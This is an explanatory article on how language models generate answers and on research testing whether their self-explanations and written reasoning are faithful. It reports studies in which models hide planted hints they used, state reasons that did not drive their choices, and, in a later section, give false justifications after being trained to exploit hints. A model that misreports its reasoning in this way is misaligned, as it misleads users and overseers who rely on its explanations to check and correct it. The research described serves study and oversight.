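# Explaining why a language model produced an output, and attributing worldview, values or intent to it

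## How a language model produces an output and what explaining it means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run such a network repeatedly, adding a word or part of a word each time. Explaining one of their answers means saying what caused it. Possible causes include the wording of the prompt, the arithmetic inside the network, the text developers trained it on, and chance. People often give another kind of explanation, saying that the model believes something, cares about something, or was trying to bring something about. Whether the evidence supports such a statement depends a good deal on how the model works.

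### From prompt to answer

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) traces what happens when a user types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" into a chat window. Software first places the user's words after a system prompt, a text that sets the model's role and tone and that the chat window does not normally show. It then splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English words mostly stay whole, while the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy breaks into 27 tokens. For each token, the software looks up a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers.

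The vectors pass through the layers of the network. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own stored numbers, called weights, to produce a new list of numbers for the next layer. The list that a layer computes for a given token is that token's activation. A prompt changes the activations but not the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next.

The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the software samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to those probabilities ("Charles" would be a likely one here). The software adds the new token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until it draws a special end-of-response token.

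Two tokens are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the prompt asks for a yes or a no, the network gives "Yes" a score of 2.0 and "No" a score of 1.5, and everything else is negligible. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

P(Yes) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 4.48) = 62%

That leaves 38% for "No". Whoever runs the system can also set a temperature, a number by which the software divides every score before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores become 4.0 and 3.0, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. At 0.1, the probability of "Yes" is over 99%. Jurafsky and Martin do the same calculation for four candidate words, and the most likely word's probability rises from 44% at temperature 1 to 95% at 0.1. Changing the temperature doesn't change the network's scores, so a setting outside the network can determine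 how often users see the less likely answer.

### One draw and the tendency behind it

Now suppose the model, at temperature 1, writes "No". The network gave that answer a 38% chance, and the random draw selected it. Someone who concludes that the model leans towards "No" is wrong, because the other answer was more likely. The prompt, the weights and the temperature explain the 62–38 split, but explaining this particular "No" also requires the random number.

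A model's output can vary even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an openly available Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts. The texts were all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because of server load. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on load, and batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When the engineers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. So the explanation of "New York City" in any of those eight runs involves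 how busy the server was, and it would be odd to look for a deeper one.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) examine a single draw by keeping its randomness fixed and changing something else. This works because sampling from softmax probabilities is equivalent to adding a random number (from the Gumbel distribution) to each token's score and taking the largest total. Suppose the random numbers in the run above were 0.2 for "Yes" and 1.0 for "No". The totals were then 2.2 and 2.5, so the output was "No". If changing a word in the prompt raises the score for "Yes" from 2.0 to 2.4 and the random numbers stay the same, the totals become 2.6 and 2.5, and the output is "Yes". The original word therefore made the difference in this run, although replacing it raises the probability of "Yes" only from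 62% to 71%.

The kind of explanation needed depends on who is asking. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a system needs to know what outputs it tends to produce, while a patient who acted on one bad answer has reason to ask why that particular answer was sampled.

### Where the scores come from

Developers don't write a language model's weights by hand; training sets them. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across billions of tokens of text, most of it from the web, and after each wrong prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. The network learns grammar, facts and whatever associations the text contains. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that begins "The professor said that he". A network trained on enough sentences like this may learn to link professors with male pronouns.

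After pretraining alone, a language model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers train it first on instructions paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of answers where a person or another model has chosen the one they prefer, and then on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. The preferred answer can still be a bad one. In one training pair about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, the preferred answer claims that Americans call all processed, bottled foods smoothies, and the rejected answer is just "Yes".

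The system prompt also affects the output. The one for Claude, Anthropic's model family, is thousands of tokens long and includes the statement that "Claude cares about people's well-being". If Claude writes something kind to a person in distress, the cause might be that statement, the preference training, the many kind sentences in the pretraining text, or all of them together. A reader can't tell which from the output alone. Nor can they tell how much of the kindness belongs to the persona, the character that a model's text expresses in a given context, and how much would persist in a different persona.

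### Why there are no stated reasons to look up

A reader can often find the reason for an ordinary program's decision in its code. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, imagine an urgent-care clinic with a written rule for sending chest-pain patients to a cardiologist the same day. An abnormal heart tracing (ECG) adds 1 point, elevated troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) adds 1, age over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear non-cardiac cause subtracts 1. Patients with at least 2 points get the same-day referral. A 70-year-old with an abnormal tracing and a pending troponin test has 1.5 points and waits. If the test shows elevated troponin, the score rises to 2.5 and the patient gets the referral. Anyone at the clinic can explain the decision and predict how a different test result would change it.

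The clinic in the story later adds a chatbot. The chatbot recommends the fast track and gives sensible-sounding reasons, but when the physician asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it replies that this depends on the overall picture. Its answer lacks the fixed link between each factor and the decision that the written rule supplied. The scene is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often real chatbots behave this way.

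A trained network has no separate line for a factor such as troponin. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, called weights. Training set them to improve the model's predictions and did not record what any of them was for. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that models learn this way as inscrutable even to their developers. For people who have the weights, the main difficulty is interpreting a network's signals. David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks at Northeastern University, points out in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that a computer scientist can record billions of these signals in minutes, while a neuroscientist may need five years to record a handful of neurons. Bau says much of the work of interpretation comes down to finding what information a network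 holds and what information it uses, which can differ because a network may hold a fact that has no influence on a given answer.

### Several questions in one "why"

Someone who asks why a language model produced an output may want to know which words in the prompt mattered, what steps in the computation led to the answer, what in training taught the network to do this, or why it gave this answer and not another.

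Explaining how a model computed an output can leave other questions about that output unanswered. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it answers "Austin". Researchers at Anthropic found activity inside the network that they associated with Texas and replaced it with the activity for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the network works out the state on the way to the capital rather than simply reproducing a memorised answer. The experiment does not show which documents the network learned from that Austin is the capital of Texas, or whether a different word in the prompt would have changed the answer.

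Questions about alternatives are easy to overlook because people usually leave the alternative unstated. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) takes the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the older model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Common methods for scoring the influence of each input word tend to pick out the last one, "from". But "crying" and "walking" also fit after "from", so explaining why the model wrote "barking" rather than "crying" requires a different part of the prompt, and explaining why it didn't write "walking" may require yet another. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) notes that people normally explain things by contrast with an alternative. If a model predicts that Ann will travel "by train", a mention of the station in the text can explain why it chose that over "on foot".

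*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) defines an explanation as something that helps answer a specified question about what information from the input a network represents internally and how that information affects the output.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a model's output can be good in two senses. It is faithful if it names the factors that caused the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers repeatedly conflated the two, and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model reached that prediction.

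When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation and instead found parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that determined its last digit. In this harmless case, the answer, 95, is right and Claude's explanation is plausible, but on this evidence the explanation is unfaithful.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights would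 not show how the system decides. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that explanations can also do harm, because people often find them persuasive when the model's answer is wrong, which makes the error harder to catch.

An explanation needs to be put to a test that it could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires such a test, and cites earlier work on methods whose explanations stay the same after researchers scramble a model's weights, which means the explanations cannot be about the model. The most widely useful check is the counterfactual test, in which a researcher changes one factor in the input, keeps the rest the same, and sees whether the output changes. If a model's stated reason for rejecting a job applicant is a short work history, the researcher can lengthen the history and run the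 model again.

The tester has to run each version of the prompt many times and compare the rates, because a single comparison can barely tell a large effect from none. With the 62–38 model from earlier, two runs on the same prompt give different answers 47% of the time. If an edit to the prompt reversed the odds to 38–62, one run before the edit and one run after would differ 53% of the time. The tester also needs to know how much trivial edits change the output, since Herrewijnen and colleagues note that even deleting a comma can change it.

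A factor can also contribute without being decisive. In the clinic's rule, the 70-year-old with an abnormal tracing and elevated troponin has 2.5 points. If the patient were 50, the score would be 2.0, which is still enough. Age adds to the score but doesn't change the outcome here, though it would in a closer case.

For these reasons, and because any readable explanation leaves out most of the computation, Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that an explanation may be faithful enough for one task or group of inputs but not for another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring this degree as an open problem, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models.

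### From what a model said to what it believes

People attribute inner states to text on very little evidence. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by applying simple substitution rules to whatever the user typed. Users became emotionally involved with it, and some asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while they typed. Anyone who read the rules could see that the program had no concern for the user. Nobody can rule out inner states in a modern network so quickly, because its weights are not a list of rules and its computation is complex. But a user's impression that a model has inner states is no better as evidence than it was with ELIZA.

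Suppose a chatbot writes that honesty matters more than kindness. We know that the model produced this sentence in one sample, given a particular system prompt and question. If we say that the model *values* honesty over kindness, we also claim that it would answer similarly if the question were reworded or the system prompt changed, and that it would give an unwelcome true answer when a comforting false one was available. If we say that it *believes* or *intends* something, we claim that it has a lasting state that helps produce what it writes and does. All of these claims need evidence from outside the sentence itself.

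## Asking a model for its reasons after it has answered

The easiest way to investigate why a chatbot gave an answer is to ask it. The reply, in which the model states reasons for its own output, is called a self-explanation and usually sounds sensible. *Mind the Gap*, a study of models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, found that self-explanations largely agree with human judgment, but that the reasoning people perceive in them differs from the model's actual reasoning.

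### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the gap between a model's explanation and how it produced the answer is unavoidable. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the software runs the same network again. A real explanation would have to draw on the activations, weights or training data behind the answer. Sarkar reasons that if the model cannot consult any of these while writing, its explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and the reasons in a single prompt may change the answer, perhaps for the better, but the explanation still has no connection to the process. Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe.

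Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real. ChatGPT said that it was, and that legal databases such as Westlaw listed it. This answer came from the same process that had produced the invented cases, so it couldn't confirm that the case was real.

Sarkar still sees a use for these replies. When asked "why?", a chatbot could state that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. If a model recommends a diagnosis and cites a blood test, a doctor can judge whether the test supports the diagnosis, whatever caused the recommendation.

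### Accurate without being a record

A self-explanation may be correct even though it is not a record of the original process. A clerk at the clinic with the written scoring rule who kept no notes could still explain last week's referral by scoring the patient again. A language model is in a somewhat similar position. Its weights haven't changed and the question is still in its context, so it can repeat much of the computation that led to the answer.

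Sarkar's premise is also too strong when the answer and the explanation belong to the same conversation. The networks behind today's chatbots compute each new token using the activations for earlier tokens, including those in the original question, so some information about the earlier computation is available. Experiments are needed to determine whether the network turns that information into a correct explanation.

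A model cannot reconstruct some causes of its answers. For example, the random number that led to an unlikely answer is not in the model's context, so even a good argument for that answer would leave it out. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that asking for an explanation can itself affect the answer, in which case the model is explaining a decision it might not have made otherwise.

### Comparing stated reasons with choices

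To check a stated reason, researchers need a separate estimate of what drove the answer. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, derived one from the model's other choices. They had models choose between two options in problems about drugs, public policies and software. In the drug problems, each drug was rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model had to pick the drug with the better five-year outcome for patients and name the single most important attribute, in the form "A. Safety." Neither option was ever better on every attribute, so each choice involved a trade-off. The study tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with more and with less reasoning before the answer.

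For each model and topic, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 problems. It codes low as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1, takes the difference between options A and B on each attribute, and multiplies that difference by a weight estimated from the choices. The result is the attribute's contribution. Leaving aside a constant for any general lean towards A, the probability of choosing A is:

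P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sum of contributions))

Suppose the weights for one model are those in the table.

| Attribute | Weight | Option A | Option B | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.0 | high | medium | +1 | +1.0 |
| Adherence | 0.3 | medium | high | −1 | −0.3 |
| Safety | 0.8 | low | high | −2 | −1.6 |
| Durability | 0.2 | medium | low | +1 | +0.2 |

The contributions add up to −0.7, so P(A) is 33% and the regression predicts B. Safety contributes most towards B, which makes it the inferred driver of the choice. Efficacy has the largest weight, but here it favours A, so someone who knew only that the model generally puts efficacy first would explain the choice wrongly. If the model chose B and named adherence as its reason, it would be citing an attribute that favoured B only slightly. Setting both drugs to medium on adherence would raise P(A) to 40%, leaving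 B more likely, while setting both to medium on safety would raise it to 71%.

On 100 new problems per topic, the regressions predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weights all four attributes equally. The choices were therefore fairly systematic, but the attribute that the model named matched the one inferred to have driven the choice only 61.0% of the time. This rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano with less reasoning on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini with more reasoning on policy. When Freedman and Toni opened fresh sessions and asked the models to score how decisive each attribute was, the match rate was 61.3%. The models weren't naming attributes at random, since they named the symmetry of the packaging in only 0.3% of cases when the researchers substituted it for durability.

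Some of the mismatches come from errors in inferring the driver. Freedman and Toni defined the driver as the attribute that most favours the option the regression predicts. When the regression predicts B and the model chooses A, a sensible reason for choosing A cannot match. The regression predicts the wrong option in about 20% of cases. If none of these cases produced a match, the named attribute matched in about 76% of the rest (61.0 divided by 80.4). Mismatches were also more common in close calls. In a further analysis, the researchers compared the named attribute with the one that most favoured the option the model actually chose. These differed in 42% of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, and in 11% where they were furthest apart.

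Even so, noise doesn't fully explain the mismatches. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the attribute named in the model's explanation differed from the driver inferred by regression, and removed each from the prompt separately. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since the models' choices vary between runs, but that applies to both figures. In these cases, the regression was a better guide than the explanation to what affected the choice.

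### Do explanations mention what had an influence?

Most questions don't have graded attributes, so researchers can instead insert a word into the text and record whether the answer changes (the word's influence) and whether the explanation includes the word (its mention). *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why Jordan stayed late, a model might answer "to be helpful". If the text reads "secretly stayed late", the model might answer "to take credit", and a faithful explanation should then mention the secrecy.

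An early version of this test looked only at insertions that changed the answer and counted how many of them the explanations mentioned. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, point out a loophole. A model that repeats the whole question in every explanation gets a perfect score, though its explanations reveal nothing about what mattered. They therefore calculate the correlation between influence and mention across all the insertions. Here is an example with 100 insertions:

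| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Answer unchanged | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Correlation = (30 × 40 − 10 × 20) / √(40 × 60 × 50 × 50) = 1,000 / 2,449 = 0.41

This model would score 75% on the early test, because it mentioned 30 of the 40 influential words. The correlation also takes into account the 20 mentions of words that made no difference. It would be 1 if the explanations mentioned every influential word and no others, and researchers count it as 0 for a model that mentions every word.

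Siegel and colleagues tested 62 openly available models with between 500 million and 72 billion weights, and the larger ones generally scored higher. The effect of post-training was less clear, because much of the difference between models with and without it was due to the length of their explanations. Longer explanations mention more of the influential words but also more of the irrelevant ones. A later version of the study, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, extends the analysis to 75 models.

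These scores are weak evidence of whether explanations disclose the factors people worry about, because the inserted words were random adjectives and adverbs. Searching for the inserted word also misses paraphrases. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests concepts rather than individual words, checking whether a model's explanations mention the concepts that most affect its answers.

Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to try to improve the explanations of two models with 8 billion weights, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They rewarded an explanation if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't. For random words, the correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", it rose to 0.66 and 0.61. Half the insertions in these tests were influential. If both kinds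 of error were equally common, a correlation of 0.66 means that explanations correctly mentioned or omitted the insertion in about 83% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but hardly at all to a different kind of insertion. After training on random words, Llama reached only 0.18 on hints, and training on hints didn't help with random words. The explanations also got shorter, which leaves a human reader with less context. A more basic concern is that Cheah and colleagues recorded before training which insertions were influential, and didn't update the record as training changed the model. They warn that part of the gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old record.

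The same study found that models that can detect an influence don't always disclose it. The researchers trained other copies of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. These copies became much better at answering that question, but when asked for an explanation, they often wrote that the word had made no difference.

### Whether the stated reasons are enough

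A factor can be necessary for an output without being sufficient. For the clinic's 70-year-old with an abnormal tracing, elevated troponin is necessary for the same-day referral but not sufficient, because it gives only one of the two points required.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how necessary and how sufficient models' stated reasons were for their answers. They tested five Claude, GPT and Gemini models, including GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning. In one task, the model read 18 facts about a client, recommended one of 13 financial advisors, and named the three facts that had influenced it most. To measure necessity, they changed one fact to a very different value and counted how often the recommendation changed. To measure sufficiency, they hid the other 17 facts and counted how often the recommendation stayed the same. On each measure,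 at least one unnamed fact scored higher than a named one in about 58% of responses.

That comparison is harsh because it sets the best of 15 unnamed facts against the worst of three named ones. Each score also rests on only three runs, so noise alone would produce some of these cases. In another task, where models rated how risky a prompt was, the figures were 26% for necessity and 9% for sufficiency, but each prompt contained only three or four risks, so there were few to overlook. The models cited attempts to bypass safety rules more often than any other risk, although plainly harmful requests had more effect on their ratings. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which facts to name. In the advisor task, the share of responses that left out a more sufficient fact fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning level.

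*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out a standard measure of sufficiency for explanations that consist of selected words. Researchers delete everything except those words and see how far the model's score for its original answer falls. If the probability of "Yes" falls only from 62% to 60%, the selected words were nearly sufficient. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that this works for language models, because they may still predict a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses one. The measure also can't be applied directly to an explanation in free prose, which doesn't pick out particular words to keep.

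Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, test a model's explanation of its answer by having the model write other inputs that fit the explanation, then checking whether it gives the same answer for those. Suppose a model flags a card payment as fraud and explains that the payment was large and made far from the cardholder's home. If it lets through many other large, distant payments, something missing from the explanation contributed to the decision. The researchers found that explanations were generally insufficient, even though the model itself had written the alternative inputs. Larger and more accurate models did little better.

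They also proved that whether the stated reasons count as sufficient can depend on which alternatives one considers. At the clinic, "abnormal tracing and elevated troponin" is a sufficient reason for referral among patients with no clear non-cardiac cause. It is not sufficient if the group includes patients who have such a cause, because they lose a point. An explanation that omits this condition is incomplete, but both of its reasons are real. Finding that an explanation is insufficient is therefore a milder criticism than finding that its reasons had no influence.

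### Predicting what the model will do next

An incomplete explanation may still help people predict a model's behaviour. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict that behaviour, with or without an explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used simulatability to build a test for recent models, which seldom follow the misleading hints that researchers planted in older tests.

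Mayne and colleagues had a model read a description, for example of a patient, and give an answer and an explanation. They then took another description from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. A separate model, the predictor, guessed how the first model would answer the new case, once after seeing only the original answer and once after also seeing the explanation. The researchers did this for 18 models with five predictors, using 7,000 pairs of cases about heart disease, diabetes, staff turnover, income, moral dilemmas and other subjects.

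The explanations improved prediction for all 18 models by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, removing between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors. (Going from 70% to 80% accuracy removes a third of the errors.) This result would be hard to account for if the explanations were unrelated to how the models decide.

However, most of the benefit doesn't depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations removed 35.9% of errors and the substitutes removed 31.7%. Across the five families, the substitutes had 88% to 95% of the original effect. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from privileged access, meaning information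 about the model's own states that an outsider couldn't get from its inputs and outputs. They suggest it could also come from what the model learned in training about its own tendencies.

Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations were seriously misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the leading ones. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its stated principle was to avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. Anyone relying on that principle would have predicted that the car would also continue straight when the researchers swapped the genders, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

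This example shouldn't be taken as typical of the misleading cases. When the task was to predict income, misleading explanations were most common where education or occupation had changed, and changes in sex or race made almost no difference to the rate. Explanations removed 43% of errors on diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas. Some errors are unavoidable because a model whose answers vary between runs can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that an ideal predictor could remove 78% of the errors, about twice the 36% that the explanations removed. All these figures are averages over yes-or-no decisions, and the predictors were language models, so people might find the explanations more or less useful.

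### Asking what would have changed the answer

A model can explain an answer by describing a case that it would have decided differently. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes a way to check such explanations. If a model recommends rejecting a job applicant, the researcher asks it to edit the résumé so that it would make the opposite recommendation. The researcher then submits the edited résumé in a separate session, where the model can't see its earlier reply, to see whether the recommendation changes. The results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation.

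An edit can pass this check and still reveal very little. Suppose a model rates a 60-year-old with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease, but would rate the same patient as low-risk at 110 or below. Saying that the rating would have been low at 80 is true but not very informative. In an earlier experiment, Mayne and other researchers asked seven models for a change that would reverse their decision. The changes nearly always worked but were often far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest such change, the models usually made one too small to work. Telling the models to consider several candidates and predict their own answer to each hardly helped.

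This is compatible with the finding that explanations help prediction. A model's explanation can be correct that lower blood pressure reduces its risk rating, even if the model can't identify the point at which the rating changes. A patient would need that point to know whether a modest reduction is enough.

### When the reason is the model's own state

Models sometimes give their own condition as a reason, such as being uncertain or stuck. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether such reports stay the same when suggestive wording changes but the situation doesn't. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to software that rejected every attempt, giving a different reason each time. Each model rated its strain from 1 to 7 at every step. It could also use a tool described as clearing its internal caches and returning it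 to a neutral state. The tool only returned a message saying the reset was complete.

After the models used the reset tool, their strain ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the runs succeeded. Since the models decided when to use it, they might have done so when their ratings were unusually high and about to fall anyway. Szeider therefore gave the models a different tool in other runs, which only checked the system's status. Claude Opus 4.5's rating fell by 1.48 points after the supposed reset and not at all after the status check. The reset tool also had the larger effect in the other three models.

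The tool's description mattered more than its message. With the description intact and a more neutral message, the average drop was 1.29 points. Szeider also told the models that the language about strain was cosmetic and that they should report only on the task. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after the reset, while Claude stopped using the tool.

Szeider suggests that the ratings may be text that fits the story of a reset, with no corresponding change inside the model. Or the description may have changed how the model processed what followed, and the ratings may have reflected that accurately, much as a patient who takes a sugar pill can truthfully report less pain. The experiment can't distinguish between these readings, but on both, the ratings were a poor guide to how the task was going. The same problem could affect a system that hands work to a person whenever the model reports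 low confidence. Szeider recommends testing for it by showing the model a meaningless message such as "calibration complete" and checking whether its stated confidence changes.

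## Reasoning that a model writes before its answer

Many current models write out reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. Because this text comes first, it can influence the answer, unlike an explanation that a user requests afterward.

### How written steps affect the answer

Suppose a user asks what 60 pens cost at £3 for a pack of 12. The model writes "60 divided by 12 is 5 packs", then "5 times 3 is 15", then "£15". By the time the network computes "£15", its input contains "5 packs". According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, this helps because one pass through the layers allows only a limited amount of computation, and even leading models can't solve a complex problem in one pass. A model that writes down an intermediate result can use it as input for the next step, as a person does when writing out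 the steps on paper.

The answer doesn't have to depend on the steps, though. The network's activations for the question may favour an answer before it writes anything. A model that writes three sentences of French history before naming Paris as the capital of France would almost certainly have named Paris without them. The network also computes the answer from the whole text, including the system prompt and the question, so a remark in the question can affect the answer even if no step mentions it.

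*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from coverage, which is whether the chain of thought contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output. A chain of thought that reads "Five packs, so £15" leaves out a multiplication, but what it does include may be accurate. One that describes a method the model didn't use is unfaithful, even if it looks complete.

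### Planting a hint

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the prompt included worked examples with the options arranged so that the right answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 sets of reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported an answer favoured by the cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

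One question asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence. When the examples did not all have (A) as the answer, the model wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, and answered "plausible". When they did, and (A) was "implausible" for this question, it wrote that "eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in American football or golf. Someone who saw only the second reply might conclude that the model knew little about soccer.

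In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a similar test at Anthropic on newer models trained to reason at length. They asked each question without a hint, then again with a hint pointing to an option the model hadn't chosen, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If the model switched to that option, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

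Some switches happen by chance, and the researchers adjusted for this. Say a model answers 100 four-option questions. After the hint, it switches 30 times to the hinted option and 4 times in total to the other two options. That is about 2 chance switches per option, so the hint probably accounts for 28 of the 30. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 7 of those 28 cases, the rate is 25%.

Both models mentioned hints less often on graduate-level science questions than on easier ones, even though hard questions need more reasoning. A model that relies on the hint doesn't have to solve the question.

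In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models during training for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of the questions, yet in five of the six set-ups they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Exame adds that they often gave false justifications for the wrong answers. This is worse than just omitting the hint, because a reader who checks the reasoning is misled about the subject as well as the model.

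### Cutting and altering the steps

A hint test shows whether a model's reasoning mentions a known influence on its answer. To find out whether the reasoning affects the answer, researchers have to change the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using an Anthropic model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

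The truncation test cut the chain of thought short at different points and had the model answer immediately. In the pens example, this would mean checking whether the model still answered "£15" when stopped after "60 divided by 12 is 5 packs", and again when given no steps at all. On three of the eight question sets, all school science, reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. How much the same model's answers depended on its reasoning therefore varied widely with the kind of question.

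Researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. If they change "5 packs" to "6 packs" and the model then answers "£18", it has used the altered step. The mistakes had the most effect on AQuA too.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. A model that still answers "£15" with "6 packs" in its reasoning may have ignored that step, or it may have corrected the error without writing the correction down. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is cut short, this shows that the model didn't need the missing steps to reach it, but those steps could still have increased the model's confidence. Edited reasoning is also text that the model might never have written, so the way the model responds to it may not be typical.

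In most of the tasks Lanham and colleagues tested, larger models' answers depended less on their written reasoning. This is partly because a more capable model gets more questions right without any steps, so it gives the same answer with or without them. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, regardless of post-training. Both findings can be true, since a larger model may need the steps less often but still follow them closely when they are there.

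### Asking the question both ways round

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without hints or editing in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate sessions. Unless X and Y are the same size, one answer should be yes and the other no. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time.

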